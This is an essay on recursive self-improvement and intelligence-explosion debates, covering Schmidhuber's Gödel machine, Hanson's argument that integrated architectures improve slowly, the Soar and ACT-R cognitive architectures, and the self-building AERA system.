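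When a technique calls *check*, the instruction first tests whether the last line of the proof has this form. It then calculates whether enough time remains to set the *switchbit* before *t*₁, since the theorem holds only for that moment. If too little time remains, it does nothing. Otherwise, it sets the bit to 1, waits until *t*₁ has passed, and starts *switchprog*. The new program can overwrite all the software, but not the memory reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

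The searcher gives shorter techniques a larger share of its time. If the programming language has ten instructions, for example, a technique of six instructions might have a probability of one in a million. The search runs in phases, each about twice as long as the last, and in each phase a technique gets a share of the time equal to its probability. If this technique needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, it will get them in the phase that lasts about a billion steps, so the searcher will have the proof after roughly two billion steps at most. A technique of twelve instructions that also needed 1,000 steps might take two quadrillion steps.

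Schmidhuber proved that this method is optimal in a limited sense. However hard the problem, the search takes at most a constant factor longer than the best proof technique. In the six-instruction example, that factor is about two million, whether the technique needs a thousand steps or a billion. Computer scientists often ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms, but these factors matter for a machine with a limited lifetime.

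### Why an executed rewrite is optimal

Programs that improve themselves in small steps often get stuck at a point where no small change helps, even though a very different program would be far better. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem rules out this problem for the Gödel machine if the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't lead to a contradiction. Whenever the machine executes a rewrite, the utility of doing so is then higher than the utility of waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative, even though the target theorem mentions only one candidate.

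The proof compares switching now with leaving the *switchbit* at 0, in which case the old program keeps searching and may later switch to something else. The utility of waiting therefore includes the reward from every better program the search would later find. If waiting for one of those programs were worth more than switching now, the target theorem would be false and the machine could not prove it.

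That last step needs slightly more than consistency, because consistent axioms can still be false. If an axiom wrongly states that new lists will keep arriving, the machine may prove that a rewrite is worthwhile when it isn't. The rewrite is guaranteed to be optimal only if the axioms are true.

The theorem also compares a rewrite only with what this particular searcher would find if it kept looking, so a "globally optimal" rewrite may not be the best program there is. A far better program adds nothing to the value of waiting if the searcher would need a trillion years to reach it.

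The proof searcher is part of the software, so the machine can rewrite it too. Schmidhuber gave the example of doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. If the machine has long left to run, it may easily prove that this is worth the few steps needed to make the change. It only has to show which choice has the higher utility, without calculating the utility of either.

A rewritten searcher could later make bad changes. The machine must take these into account before the first switch, because the utility of switching depends on everything the new program will do, including its later rewrites. Otherwise it might need a second program to check its rewriting method, a third to check the second, and so on. Schmidhuber wrote that a proof of a target theorem collapses all these levels into one. However, Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs,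 makes such a proof harder to obtain.

The same requirement protects the machine's goal. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, considered whether the machine might replace its utility function with a bogus one that promises enormous rewards. It would first have to prove that the replacement was useful according to its present utility function, and a program that pursues imaginary rewards is likely to collect fewer real ones. The machine can also change its axioms if it can prove from the old ones that the change is useful. For example, it might add a theorem it often needs, to avoid deriving it each time.

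### A sorting example

A Gödel machine might earn one point for each list of 1,000 numbers it sorts. Its initial routine compares every number with every other, which takes about a million steps (1,000 × 1,000). The proof searcher then finds a routine that splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results. The merging takes about ten rounds, each handling all 1,000 numbers, so the new routine needs about 10,000 steps.

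After the proof search, the machine has 600 million steps left to run. In that time the old routine would sort 600 lists, and the new one 60,000. Even if installing the new routine took a million steps, the machine would sort only 100 fewer lists.

Besides this difference in speed, the machine must prove that the new routine sorts every possible list correctly and that the code in *switchprog* will install it without damaging anything else. The proof must also account for how long the lists will be. For a list of ten numbers, the old routine takes about 100 steps and the new one about 33, so the gain would be much smaller.

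The lists must also arrive quickly enough. If the machine receives only one list every million steps, the old routine can handle all 600, and the new one earns nothing extra unless the machine has another use for the spare time. The target theorem would then be false, because it requires a strict gain. Schmidhuber also described a relaxed version in which ">" becomes "≥". That version would let the machine install the new routine if it could prove that the change would do no harm.

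Finally, the machine has to compare switching now with waiting. Suppose that another 100 million steps of proof search would lead to an even better routine, which needs only 5,000 steps per list. The machine divides its time equally between searching and sorting until it finds this routine, then only sorts. It therefore finds the routine after 200 million steps, having spent 100 million of them on sorting.

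| Choice | Lists sorted during the search | Lists sorted afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old routine and continue searching | 100 | 80,000 | 80,100 |
| Install the 10,000-step routine and delete the searcher | No search | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Install the 10,000-step routine and keep the searcher | 10,000 | 80,000 | 90,000 |

Installing the new routine and deleting the searcher would be a hundred times better than using the old routine forever, but worse than waiting. So if the axioms are true, the machine can't prove a target theorem for that rewrite. It may be able to prove one for the rewrite that keeps the searcher, which beats waiting by 9,900 lists.

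A real machine would not know in advance what its search would find. It could more easily justify a rewrite that changed only the sorting routine, because the new program could still find anything the old one could, just as soon. Schmidhuber likewise expected limited rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones. He imagined an agent that has an empty fridge at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that it will go hungry unless it leaves now. It can therefore change its plans to leave immediately and settle the details on the way.

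### AIXI and its fixed search code

The closest earlier designs came from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. His AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent in an unknown environment. It weights every computable way the environment might behave and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. This generally takes unlimited computing power, so AIXI is useful as a standard for judging other agents but not as a program to run. It has no reason to rewrite itself for speed, because the model doesn't include computing time.

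Hutter also designed AIXI(t,l), a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length. Before it begins to act, it searches all proofs up to a certain length for programs of at most *l* bits that provably never overestimate their own future reward. At each decision, it runs each of these programs for up to *t* steps and follows the one with the highest estimate. If *l* is 100, it may have to run as many as 2¹⁰⁰ programs, or about 10³⁰, for every decision.

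AIXI(t,l) never changes its own code. It can be optimal if we ignore constant factors, but Schmidhuber estimated that such methods typically suffer constant slowdowns far greater than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A Gödel machine could start with AIXI(t,l) as its problem solver and replace it later. If the best policy were to keep pressing a lever, for example, AIXI(t,l) would spend an enormous amount of time on its set-up phase before earning any reward. Given a few simple axioms about the lever, the Gödel machine could soon prove that it should abandon the set-up and start pressing.

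This advantage depends on finding the proof. The Gödel machine's initial search method has a large constant factor of its own, and the machine must keep using that method until it proves that a change would help.

### When, or whether, a rewrite comes

The optimality theorem guarantees the quality of any rewrite the machine executes. It does not limit how long the machine may take to find one, so a Gödel machine that never rewrites itself also satisfies the theorem.

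Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, and the statement that a rewrite is useful may be one of them. Even a Gödel machine with unlimited computing power would have to ignore such a rewrite. A real one would also miss any rewrite whose proof was too long for its time and memory. Schmidhuber noted that one can construct environments in which the machine will never prove a target theorem.

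In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved a related result, that no automatic test of proposed new programs can always finish, accept every real improvement and reject everything else. For any test that always finishes, they constructed a program that runs the test on itself, then does badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it, so the test is wrong either way. They also showed that the problem remains if the machine only has to pick out one improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains one. The Gödel machine gets its guarantee by requiring a proof, but it therefore misses some good rewrites.

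Schmidhuber did not think these limits should worry us, because if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, "humans cannot do much either". This seems to overlook that people often adopt better software because it did well in tests, without proving anything about it. He could reply that a Gödel machine can use tests too. The *state2theorem* instruction turns test results into premises, from which the machine might prove that a change would raise its expected reward. But its designers would have to supply good axioms connecting past results with future ones.

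Self-rewriting also can't let the machine compute anything that an ordinary computer can't. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats both the machine's program and its proof searcher as data that change while the machine runs. If an ordinary computer can carry out the whole process, every rewritten version can compute only what such a computer already could. The machine can still become much faster, which matters most for takeoff.

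Whether the machine speeds up enough for a fast takeoff depends on how hard successive proofs are. Suppose each rewrite doubles the proof searcher's speed. If every proof takes the same amount of work, the wait for each rewrite will be half as long as the one before, as in Ord's case of vertical growth. If each proof takes twice as much work as the last, the waits will stay the same length, and if each takes four times as much, the waits will double every time. The optimality theorem holds in all three cases, so it doesn't by itself imply a fast takeoff.

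The best rewrite might even end self-improvement. Schmidhuber pointed out that in some environments the machine earns the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible, forever. It may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. This would be optimal according to its utility function but would leave the machine less intelligent.

In the Serious Science lecture *Gödel Machine*, Schmidhuber said that Gödel machines formalize Good's informal remarks about an intelligence explosion "in a certain sense". Some of their examples are alike. Good mentioned a science-fiction story about a machine that refused to design a better one because it didn't want to lose its job, and replied that it could gradually improve itself instead by acquiring new equipment. Schmidhuber suggested that a Gödel machine with a life of 100 years might spend ten of them building faster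 hardware, if it could prove that this would be worthwhile. But he formalized only the test that each improvement has to pass, and his theorem doesn't show that there will be a long series of improvements, as Good expected.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes the Gödel machine as the strictest mathematical form of recursive self-improvement. It notes that practical systems have dropped the requirement for proof, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did by measuring results on benchmarks instead.

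Schmidhuber's forecasts of rapid progress rest on other arguments. In his paper *2006*, Schmidhuber (2007) listed major turning points in history and found that the gaps between them kept halving, so that they seemed to converge around 2040. He asked whether practical Gödel machines would start a "runaway evolution" of self-improving superminds about ten years before that. He advised readers to treat the list with caution, because he was born in 1963 and wanted to live to see the event, and because people might simply remember recent history in more detail. He also said that optimal methods of this kind were not yet practical, because they could need a huge amount of computation to get started.

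He remains optimistic about recursive self-improvement in general. In the Der Spiegel article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, Schlak (2026) quotes him as saying that its only limits are the speed of light and the available computing power. But he expects the real leap to come from robots that can use our machines and tools to build more robots. If he is right, the pace will depend partly on how quickly the robots can build things, however fast their software finds proofs.

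## The case that integrated architectures improve slowly

Robin Hanson thinks a mind would need many thousands of improvements, rather than a handful, to become far more capable, and most of his case against a sudden takeoff follows from this. He has argued this since 2008 on his blog, Overcoming Bias, first in the debate with Yudkowsky and later in response to Bostrom's book and to new AI systems.

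The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, and Hanson thinks an economy dominated by AI might double every few months, after a transition of roughly a decade. But he objects to the idea of a local explosion, in which one project's system starts out weaker than a single person with ordinary tools and within weeks overpowers everyone else combined. To do that, the system would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world put together.

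### Thousands of modules

For Hanson, "intelligence" is just a name for doing well, on average, at many mental tasks. Evolution filled the human brain with useful modules, and most tasks use many of them at once. By 2014, when he wrote about this, programmers had been building software modules for about seventy years and were still far from matching the brain's. He thought a system with broad abilities would probably need thousands of good modules.

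A system that could out-innovate the world would need much better versions of nearly all of them, because innovation is a broad task. To be much better at learning, for example, it would have to be much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. Hanson took a similar view of far simpler minds in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). AI researchers might say they could already reproduce an insect's core abilities, but he thought its intelligence lay largely in doing many small things reliably in complicated surroundings.

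Hanson also thinks modules improve mostly through small gains made by the people who build and use them. In his book with Yudkowsky, he imagines a company called UberTool that uses its tools only to make better tools, and keeps them secret until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Engelbart's plan for tools that help to build better tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate from a large community.

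Yudkowsky thought an AI could escape Engelbart's problem by finding a better design for thinking itself. Hanson accepted in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) that this was the key issue. If a few very powerful insights into the architecture of thinking remain undiscovered, a team that finds one could build an AI that finds the next before anyone else does. Hanson didn't count the speed of computer chips or the ease of editing code as such insights, because every competing team has them. His argument is about which team would pull ahead, not how quickly AI as a whole would improve.

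Yudkowsky had several reasons to think that such insights exist. One is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which might mean that a single underlying feature makes some minds better at everything. Hanson answered that if most tasks use many modules, scores will rise and fall together even when the modules vary independently. Another reason is that humans have completely outcompeted chimpanzees, whose brains are much like ours. Hanson credited culture, which language and free hands allowed people to build up and pass on. He argued that culture brings little benefit until a species has enough of it, and then brings a great deal. This explains our success without assuming that our brains are much better designed. But it also means that a modest difference between brains once had enormous effects, and an AI might cross another such threshold.

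Hanson's doubts about architecture also come from experience. According to his university page, *Robin D. Hanson*, he spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He recalled that in his years as an AI researcher, the choice between reasonable architectures never made a huge difference. He also found that getting many details right mattered more, and that most new architectures rearranged old ones. He took a similar lesson from EURISKO, whose author, Doug Lenat, concluded that it needed knowledge more than a better design and went on to build Cyc, a huge store of knowledge. Hanson's testimony is useful but limited, because he left the field in the 1990s, when no approach to general AI worked very well, and you can't learn how much a good architecture would help by comparing several poor ones.

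### Why nobody fears a perfect city

Hanson's best-known illustration is *Is The City-ularity Near?* (2010). New York is valuable mainly because of how it brings people together, and by one estimate the land in and around it was worth $28 trillion in 2006. Yet much of its layout dates from the days of horses and typewriters, and nobody deeply understands why it works so well.

He then imagined that some geniuses discover a mathematical theory of cities and use it to design a city in which each improvement attracts more people, making the next improvement more valuable. Everyone moves there, and the designers earn trillions, which they spend on better theories and finally on a war machine that conquers the world.

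Hanson wrote that nobody worries about a sudden leap in city design, because nobody expects a theory that would make one possible. A city works well mostly because its people have got "lots of details right", and each change has costs to weigh against the hoped-for gain. Building from scratch avoids some of those costs, but it helps only if the designers already know which changes are good. He thought the parts of a mind depend on each other much as citizens do, so nobody could know enough to redesign a mind all at once.

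The analogy with a city is weakest on how easily changes can be tried. A program can make a thousand copies of itself, try a different change in each, and keep the best one. If a new version fails, it can go back to the old one. A city can't experiment this way, so an AI would discover good details much faster. It would still need tests that show whether a change is good, and for broad abilities some of those tests may have to take place in the outside world.

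### The bottleneck arithmetic

The claim that improving one module does little for the whole system has a close parallel in computing. Suppose a task passes through 100 modules in turn, each taking one second. If engineers make 10 of the modules ten times faster, those 10 take one second in total, but the other 90 still take 90 seconds. The task then takes 91 seconds instead of 100, so it runs only 1.10 times as fast.

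| Modules made ten times faster | Time for the whole task | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91 seconds | 1.10 times |
| 50 | 55 seconds | 1.8 times |
| 90 | 19 seconds | 5.3 times |
| 99 | 10.9 seconds | 9.2 times |
| 100 | 10 seconds | 10 times |

Even if the first 10 modules took no time, the task would run only 1.11 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a job nobody has sped up limits how fast the whole job can run.

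This model describes time and is only an analogy for ability, because abilities combine in many ways rather than simply adding up as times do. A mind with a poor memory might compensate by taking good notes, so the weak module would matter less than the table suggests. But a robot that can't see might fail at nearly every task, so a single new module would greatly improve it.

The table's figures also hold only if engineers have to improve each module separately. Suppose every module spends half its time on the same search routine. Making that routine ten times faster cuts the task to 55 seconds, the same result as speeding up 50 modules one by one. If the routine accounts for 90 percent of the time, the task takes 19 seconds. A defender of seed AI would naturally make this reply to Hanson, since Yudkowsky expected improvements to memory or reasoning to help with everything the AI did. Hanson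 doesn't deny that general tools exist, but he thinks they account for a small share of what any broad system can do and that specialized detail accounts for the rest.

### When one change breaks another

Unlike in the cases so far, improving one module of a tightly connected system can make the whole system worse. Suppose a robot's vision module reports every object as slightly nearer than it is. The programmers of its planning module tuned the safety margin until the robot stopped scraping doorways, and a small margin was enough because the vision error already kept the robot farther from objects. If someone now installs a more accurate vision module, the robot starts scraping doorways again, even though the new module does better on every vision test.

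Whoever changes a module has to test the others that depend on it, and the work grows with the number of connections. Ten modules have 45 possible pairs, and a hundred have 4,950. If good interfaces let each of the hundred exchange data with only four others, there are 200 connections to check. Programmers try to keep modules independent by writing them in a general way, but Hanson considers this hard. He thinks much software innovation consists of making a new module that closely resembles an old one but works in a slightly different setting.

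McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, worked out how much such connections might slow progress. Their model concerns the cost of a technology with many components. At each attempt, an inventor picks a component at random and draws new random costs for it and for every other component it affects. The inventor keeps the change only if the total cost of that group falls. After many attempts, the cost of the whole technology follows a simple rule:

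cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

Here *d* is the number of components that each change affects, including the one the inventor picked, and *γ* measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If *γ* is 1 and each change affects only its own component, the cost halves whenever the number of attempts doubles. If each change affects three components, the cost falls by only about 20 percent with each doubling, because a random change has to improve the group of three as a whole. Cutting the cost to a tenth then takes about a thousand times as many attempts, instead of ten times as many with independent components.

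The number of components doesn't appear in the exponent, so a larger design improves at the same long-run rate, though it takes longer to start. If minds behave like this, Hanson's thousands of modules wouldn't slow progress much in the long run unless changes to each one affected many others. Some connections also matter more than others. When a few components are much harder to improve than the rest, they come to account for most of the cost, and the technology's cost stagnates for long periods between occasional large drops.

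The same formula gives a rough idea of what recursion would add. Suppose the technology is an AI's own improver, and halving its cost lets it make twice as many attempts a day. With *γ* at 1 and independent components, its efficiency would grow exponentially. If each change affected three components instead, a tenfold gain in efficiency would take about a hundred times the time already spent, compared with a thousand times without feedback. Coupling this strong would prevent an explosion even though every gain fed back into the search.

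But the model assumes an inventor who tries changes at random, without understanding the design, so it describes evolution better than it describes a seed AI. Insight and refactoring, the advantages Yudkowsky had in mind, could let a seed AI skip most of the bad changes and reduce the number of parts that each change affects. The model shows only how large these effects would have to be for it to improve quickly.

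Coupling persists when training replaces design. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes something similar in language models in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). After a model's main training, developers train it further to make it useful. Lambert estimates that over 90 percent of the difficulty in doing this well lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities.

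### The record of Soar and ACT-R

If integrated architectures improve slowly, we should see it in the history of the ones people have built by hand. Two of the longest-running are Soar, whose developers aim at general AI agents, and ACT-R, which psychologists use mainly to model human thinking. Both are cognitive architectures, which provide the memories, processes and connections that a mind would use for any task. The knowledge for each task still has to be written or learned.

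*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes a structure that the two architectures share. Perception puts information in working memory, and rules in procedural memory respond to it by choosing one action at a time, such as moving or looking up a fact in long-term memory. Complex thought is a long chain of these steps, each representing about a twentieth of a second of human thinking. A program can learn new rules and facts, but it can't change its modules or the connections between them, so people have had to make every improvement to the architecture.

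*Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019) traces Soar's roots to 1956 and dates its first version to 1982. ACT-R grew out of a 1973 model of human memory.

| Date | Architecture | What it gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Forerunner of ACT-R | A model of how people remember facts, to which a later version added a memory for skills |
| 1982 | Soar | A first version that solved problems with symbolic rules |
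| Mid-1980s | Soar | The ability to handle part of a real job, configuring computers for customers, and to turn slow planning into automatic rules |
| 1990s | ACT-R | Optional modules for perception and movement |
| 1997 | Soar | Simulated pilots that took part in a 48-hour military exercise |
| 2005 | ACT-R | Completely rewritten code, with more flexible rules |
| By 2011 | Soar | A memory for past episodes, and ways to represent knowledge other than symbols |
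| 2015 | ACT-R | Memories that no longer have to fit types defined in advance |

*Xapagy* (2011), which presents a rival architecture, describes Soar's episodic memory as relatively recent, although Soar was almost thirty years old by then. Researchers have built more than a hundred systems with Soar, most of them for toy tasks and puzzles. ACT-R has had a wider practical effect, because thousands of American schools have used tutoring programs based on it that model a student's thinking.

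Laird's comparison also shows how one design choice can affect other modules. ACT-R's working memory consists of a fixed set of small stores, while Soar's can hold any number of items. ACT-R's limit helps it imitate human short-term memory, but its programs must keep many intermediate results in long-term memory, and people who build practical agents with it often have to add task-specific stores. Soar avoids these problems but is less suited to modeling how people manage short-term memory.

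This record fits Hanson's view. Progress took decades and came one feature at a time. Two groups with different goals also arrived at such similar structures that Laird and others could describe a "Common Model" behind both, much as Hanson would expect if researchers keep rediscovering the same architectures. But the record is a poor measure of how fast a seed AI could improve. The teams were small, ACT-R's developers wanted it to match human behavior, including human limits, and neither system could work on its own design. Thórisson agrees that integration by hand is slow, but he attributes the slowness to the manual work and wants systems that do more of it themselves.

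### AlphaGo Zero

The strongest challenge to the many-modules view came from learned systems. Programs for games such as chess and Go had traditionally combined many hand-made pieces of knowledge about the game. In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without these pieces or any human games, by playing against itself using a neural network and a method of searching through possible moves. Yudkowsky pointed out that discarding everything people knew about Go had made the program stronger, which to him looked nothing like Hanson's world of slowly accumulating modules.

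Hanson had already answered a similar claim about the earlier AlphaGo by comparing firms with nations. A small team can sometimes transform a single product, so the fortunes of firms are uneven, but a nation's economy combines the work of so many teams that no single innovation changes it much. He argued that a Go program is like a product, whereas a general AI would need abilities as broad as a nation's.

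After AlphaGo Zero, he added that computer science has long had simple tools with superhuman abilities, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He expected others to follow but saw no reason to think that any of them would be the last one needed, or that a few simple tools would ever be enough. In real software, people combine simple tools in such complicated ways that managing the complexity becomes the main problem. He agreed that neither his view nor Yudkowsky's was easy to disprove.

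Yudkowsky complained on a podcast that if Hanson could always say that today's systems were too narrow to count, nothing short of the end of the world would change his mind. Hanson replied in 2018 that one big advance shouldn't alter our estimate of how often big advances happen any more than one big earthquake should, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He proposed a test based on citations. If machine learning advances in unusually large jumps, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of citations. In most fields, citations follow nearly the same distribution once we allow for the field's average, and he expected machine learning to be no different. He acknowledged that the test might be flawed because citations might depend on how a paper ranks within its field and not on how big an advance it makes.

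One reader of the exchange, who leaned toward Hanson, proposed a more direct test. If AI systems became more capable over many years without becoming more complex, that would count against Hanson. AlphaGo Zero was only one such case, but large language models soon provided a much broader one.

### Language models and the "Foom Update"

Hanson reconsidered his position in *Foom Update* (2022), acknowledging that recent AI systems with fairly simple architectures and basic algorithms performed impressively on a wide range of tasks after training on very large datasets. He took this as a sign that architecture substantially influenced performance, though he wasn't sure its influence was greater than in most earlier AI systems.

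He still thought a local explosion unlikely. The new systems had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement", so they didn't resemble the seed AI of Yudkowsky's argument. The best of them were also not much better than the second and third best, which was weak evidence against one system getting far ahead of all the others.

Language models support part of Hanson's view. In 2011 he predicted that superintelligences would owe their broad abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources", with architecture as a minor addition. That fairly describes a simple network with billions of weights that learns from an enormous amount of text. Millions of people wrote that text, so in a sense the whole world contributed the details.

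But Hanson was largely wrong to expect that people would assemble those details module by module. One training process produced skills in translation, programming and law together, and a better process can improve all of them at once. This mistake made his forecasts worse. In 2017 he estimated from past rates of progress that AI with human-level abilities across the whole economy might be centuries away, assuming that progress would continue to come field by field.

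His remark about self-improvement is also dated. In 2023 he wrote that a language model could not even attempt a rapid takeoff without being very good at designing and testing new architectures. AI systems have since begun to do some of this work. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports on a study of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that faster growth in computing power could not explain why Anthropic's progress had accelerated in late 2025, and it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. The other main reply to the bottleneck argument is that a better improver speeds up work on every part of the system, however many parts there are.

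Skeptics respond that the improver has bottlenecks too. Lambert thinks AI agents are good at raising a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures at once. He also doubts that a laboratory can make full use of thousands of agents. A researcher may gain a lot from three or four, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan likewise expects AI to take over every task that people can specify clearly, leaving people with the essential but hard-to-define steps in between.

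Amdahl's law quantifies this objection. If people's steps take up a tenth of the research process and AI does the rest instantly, research goes at most ten times faster. That limit rules out an explosion but still allows ten years of progress in one, and it disappears if AI learns to do the remaining steps. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects something like this, because AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing to add four-digit numbers in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. However, checking a proof is often much easier than telling whether one model is better than another across everything its users need.

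Hanson claimed that no single project could outrun all the others, so faster research in one laboratory isn't enough to refute him. Lambert says two or perhaps three laboratories now have the best models and the resources to build the next ones. That is much more concentrated than the worldwide community of small contributors Hanson described, but no project is yet far ahead of the others. If AI speeds up all the leading laboratories by similar amounts, progress could be very fast without producing the local explosion he argued against.

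## The case for designed systems that grow through experience

In his argument about many modules, Hanson assumes that people fit the modules together. Some researchers agree that a mind needs a great many interdependent parts, but they think people should write only a small starting program and let it build the rest as it learns. They expect slow progress at first, because someone has to teach the program much as they would a child, but some expect very fast progress later.

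The AI developer Peter Voss described an early plan of this kind in *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002). He wanted to design a seed with a few basic skills and guide it to maturity. The seed would first use those skills to gather a large amount of knowledge, then come to understand its own design well enough to improve it deliberately. Yudkowsky's seed AI works on small pieces of its own code from early on, whereas Voss's would begin by learning about the world.

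### Why hand-built minds stop growing

Kristinn Thórisson, a computer scientist at Reykjavik University, came to a similar view after a decade of joining software modules by hand. He had worked on software that let Honda's ASIMO robot play board games with children, and on an artificial radio host that learned not to interrupt its guests. Some of his systems had more than 80 modules, most only a few pages of code long. In both the robot and the radio host, removing any one module broke the system.

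Thórisson and his collaborators had developed a method for building such systems that let them add modules without constantly rewriting the whole. But in *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.*, Thórisson (2009) judged that the method was at best a linear improvement on standard ones, while he thought general intelligence would need exponentially larger systems. Modules that rarely interacted did so in complicated ways that the programmers struggled to understand, and these problems multiplied as the system grew. Some modules, such as commercial speech recognizers, were closed products that the team could not change.

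Thórisson explained that engineers normally divide a large problem into pieces, solve each one and join the solutions, which works if the pieces affect each other in few and simple ways. In a mind, he argued, some parts have many connections and others have few, and some connections are rigid while others are loose. The parts also do very different jobs, so understanding one helps little with understanding another. Any way of dividing such a system ignores connections that matter. He compared this to trying to understand an ecosystem by studying one lake and three species.

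Attention illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a robot is crossing a room when somebody calls its name. It may need to slow its walking, turn its camera and give its speech recognizer more computing time, all at once. No single module can do this, because attention has to change how all of them work internally. Programmers can't add it if each module is a sealed box with fixed inputs and outputs. Thórisson thought the same was true of learning that involves the whole system.

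He concluded that a general AI would have to write most of its own code, organize its own architecture, and be built from very small components. Larger components take more intelligence to understand, so a system that starts out stupid can only work on extremely simple ones. He had in mind hundreds of thousands of components, each no bigger than a short function, though he admitted he didn't know whether they had to be so small. He knew of one system built this way, which ran in a theater production in Paris in 2005.

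Language models have since confirmed his doubts about assembly by hand, but they grew without small, readable parts, so growth doesn't always require such parts. A system that is supposed to understand what it is changing may still need them.

### How AERA builds itself

Thórisson, Eric Nivel and others put these ideas into a working program called AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture). *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes how AERA starts from a seed, a small amount of code written by its designers. The seed contains a few top-level goals, some basic commands, and a few rules that connect the goals to things the system can observe.

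AERA stores knowledge of cause and effect in small pieces of code called models. Each model links a cause to a result, and the system can use it in both directions. One model might link "the hand grabs the cube" to "the hand holds the cube". When the system detects a hand grabbing the cube, the model predicts that the hand will hold it. When the goal is to hold the cube, the same model makes grabbing it a subgoal. To plan how to move the cube to the left, the system chains such steps backward from the cube's new position to a command that the arm can carry out.

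The system adds a model when something surprises it, either because a prediction failed or because it reached a goal it hadn't expected to reach. It looks back through its recent observations for a possible cause and writes a model for each candidate, on the rough assumption that whatever came earlier may have caused what came later. Most of these guesses will be wrong, so AERA keeps a score for every model:

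reliability = correct predictions / (all predictions + 1)

A model that has made one prediction and got it right scores 1/2. After nine correct predictions out of nine, it scores 9/10. For a chain of models, the system multiplies their scores, so a plan that relies on three models at 0.9 has an estimated chance of success of about 0.73. A new model therefore has little influence until it has built up a record. If an established model's score falls below a certain level, it keeps making predictions, but the rest of the system ignores them. The system starts using its predictions again if the score recovers, and deletes the model if the score falls further.

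Nivel and colleagues give the example of finding a bus to the university. Two yellow buses on line 19, with different license plates, go there, while yellow buses on lines 14 and 15 don't. The system first writes a separate rule for each bus it has seen, then writes more general rules that leave out details that vary, such as the license plate. If line 19 keeps reaching the university, the rule about line 19 survives and the others gradually disappear.

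AERA never has enough time to apply every model to every observation. It treats each pairing of a model with an observation as a small job and ranks the jobs by their urgency and their likely value to its current goals. When time is short, it runs only the most pressing jobs and postpones or may drop the rest. It explores less promising jobs when it has time to spare. This ranking is AERA's form of attention, and it applies to everything the system does.

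AERA addresses the problem of integration mainly by using the same kind of small program, called a model, for both planning and learning. Both consist of running and scoring these models, so there are no separate planning and learning modules to connect. All models have the same format, so any model can use the output of any other. The system also tests each new model while all the others are running, so if a model works badly with the rest, its score soon falls.

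However, AERA still has some hand-built parts. Nivel and colleagues let it use specialized devices for jobs such as speech recognition and machine vision, because they thought these devices would always be more efficient than a general solution. AERA's designers also wrote the executive, the program that runs, scores and schedules the models. The system can change some of the executive's settings, such as the score at which it drops a model, but not its algorithms. The designers also fixed the system's motivations, to keep it from rewriting its way out of its constraints.

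AERA therefore rewrites most of its knowledge but not its learning procedure. Its designers call it recursive because better models lead to better goals and better use of time, which help it learn still better models. That is a real feedback loop, but Clune, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed, handcrafted procedures of this kind fundamentally limit how fast a self-improving system can get better.

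### Learning to conduct an interview

Nivel and colleagues tested AERA by having it watch one person interview another. The two sat apart and saw each other on screen as animated figures, with a table of objects between them. Motion sensors tracked their heads and arms, and microphones recorded their speech. The program, which they called S1, received this data in real time and had to learn to take over either role.

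| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Asking someone to move blocks, or moving them | Asking or answering questions about recycling |
| Objects | Three cubes and two spheres | A can, two bottles, a box, a newspaper and a wooden cube |
| Language | A fixed set of sentence fragments | 100 words, with no grammar supplied |
| Time spent observing | About 2.5 minutes | About 20 hours |
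| Turns observed | About 17 | About 8,000 |
| Errors afterwards | 0 | 0 |

After watching, S1 took each role in live conversation with a person. In the second experiment, the team recorded tens of minutes of conversation in each role and found no mistakes. S1 put words in the right order, pointed at objects at the right moment and took turns without long pauses. Its behavior was slightly simpler than that of the people it had watched. In one test, the person being interviewed deliberately took too long over the first questions, which S1 had never seen anyone do. S1 predicted that the interview would overrun and interrupted them.

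This was an impressive result for 2013, but S1's developers had built in a good deal beforehand. S1 started with commands to move its hand, grab, release and point, along with information about what each command would do. It received its observations already sorted into categories such as color, object type and speaker. The Microsoft speech recognizer made so many errors that the team limited its output to the 100 words in use. The seed also specified what counted as success, such as rewarding an interviewer for getting the other person to speak.

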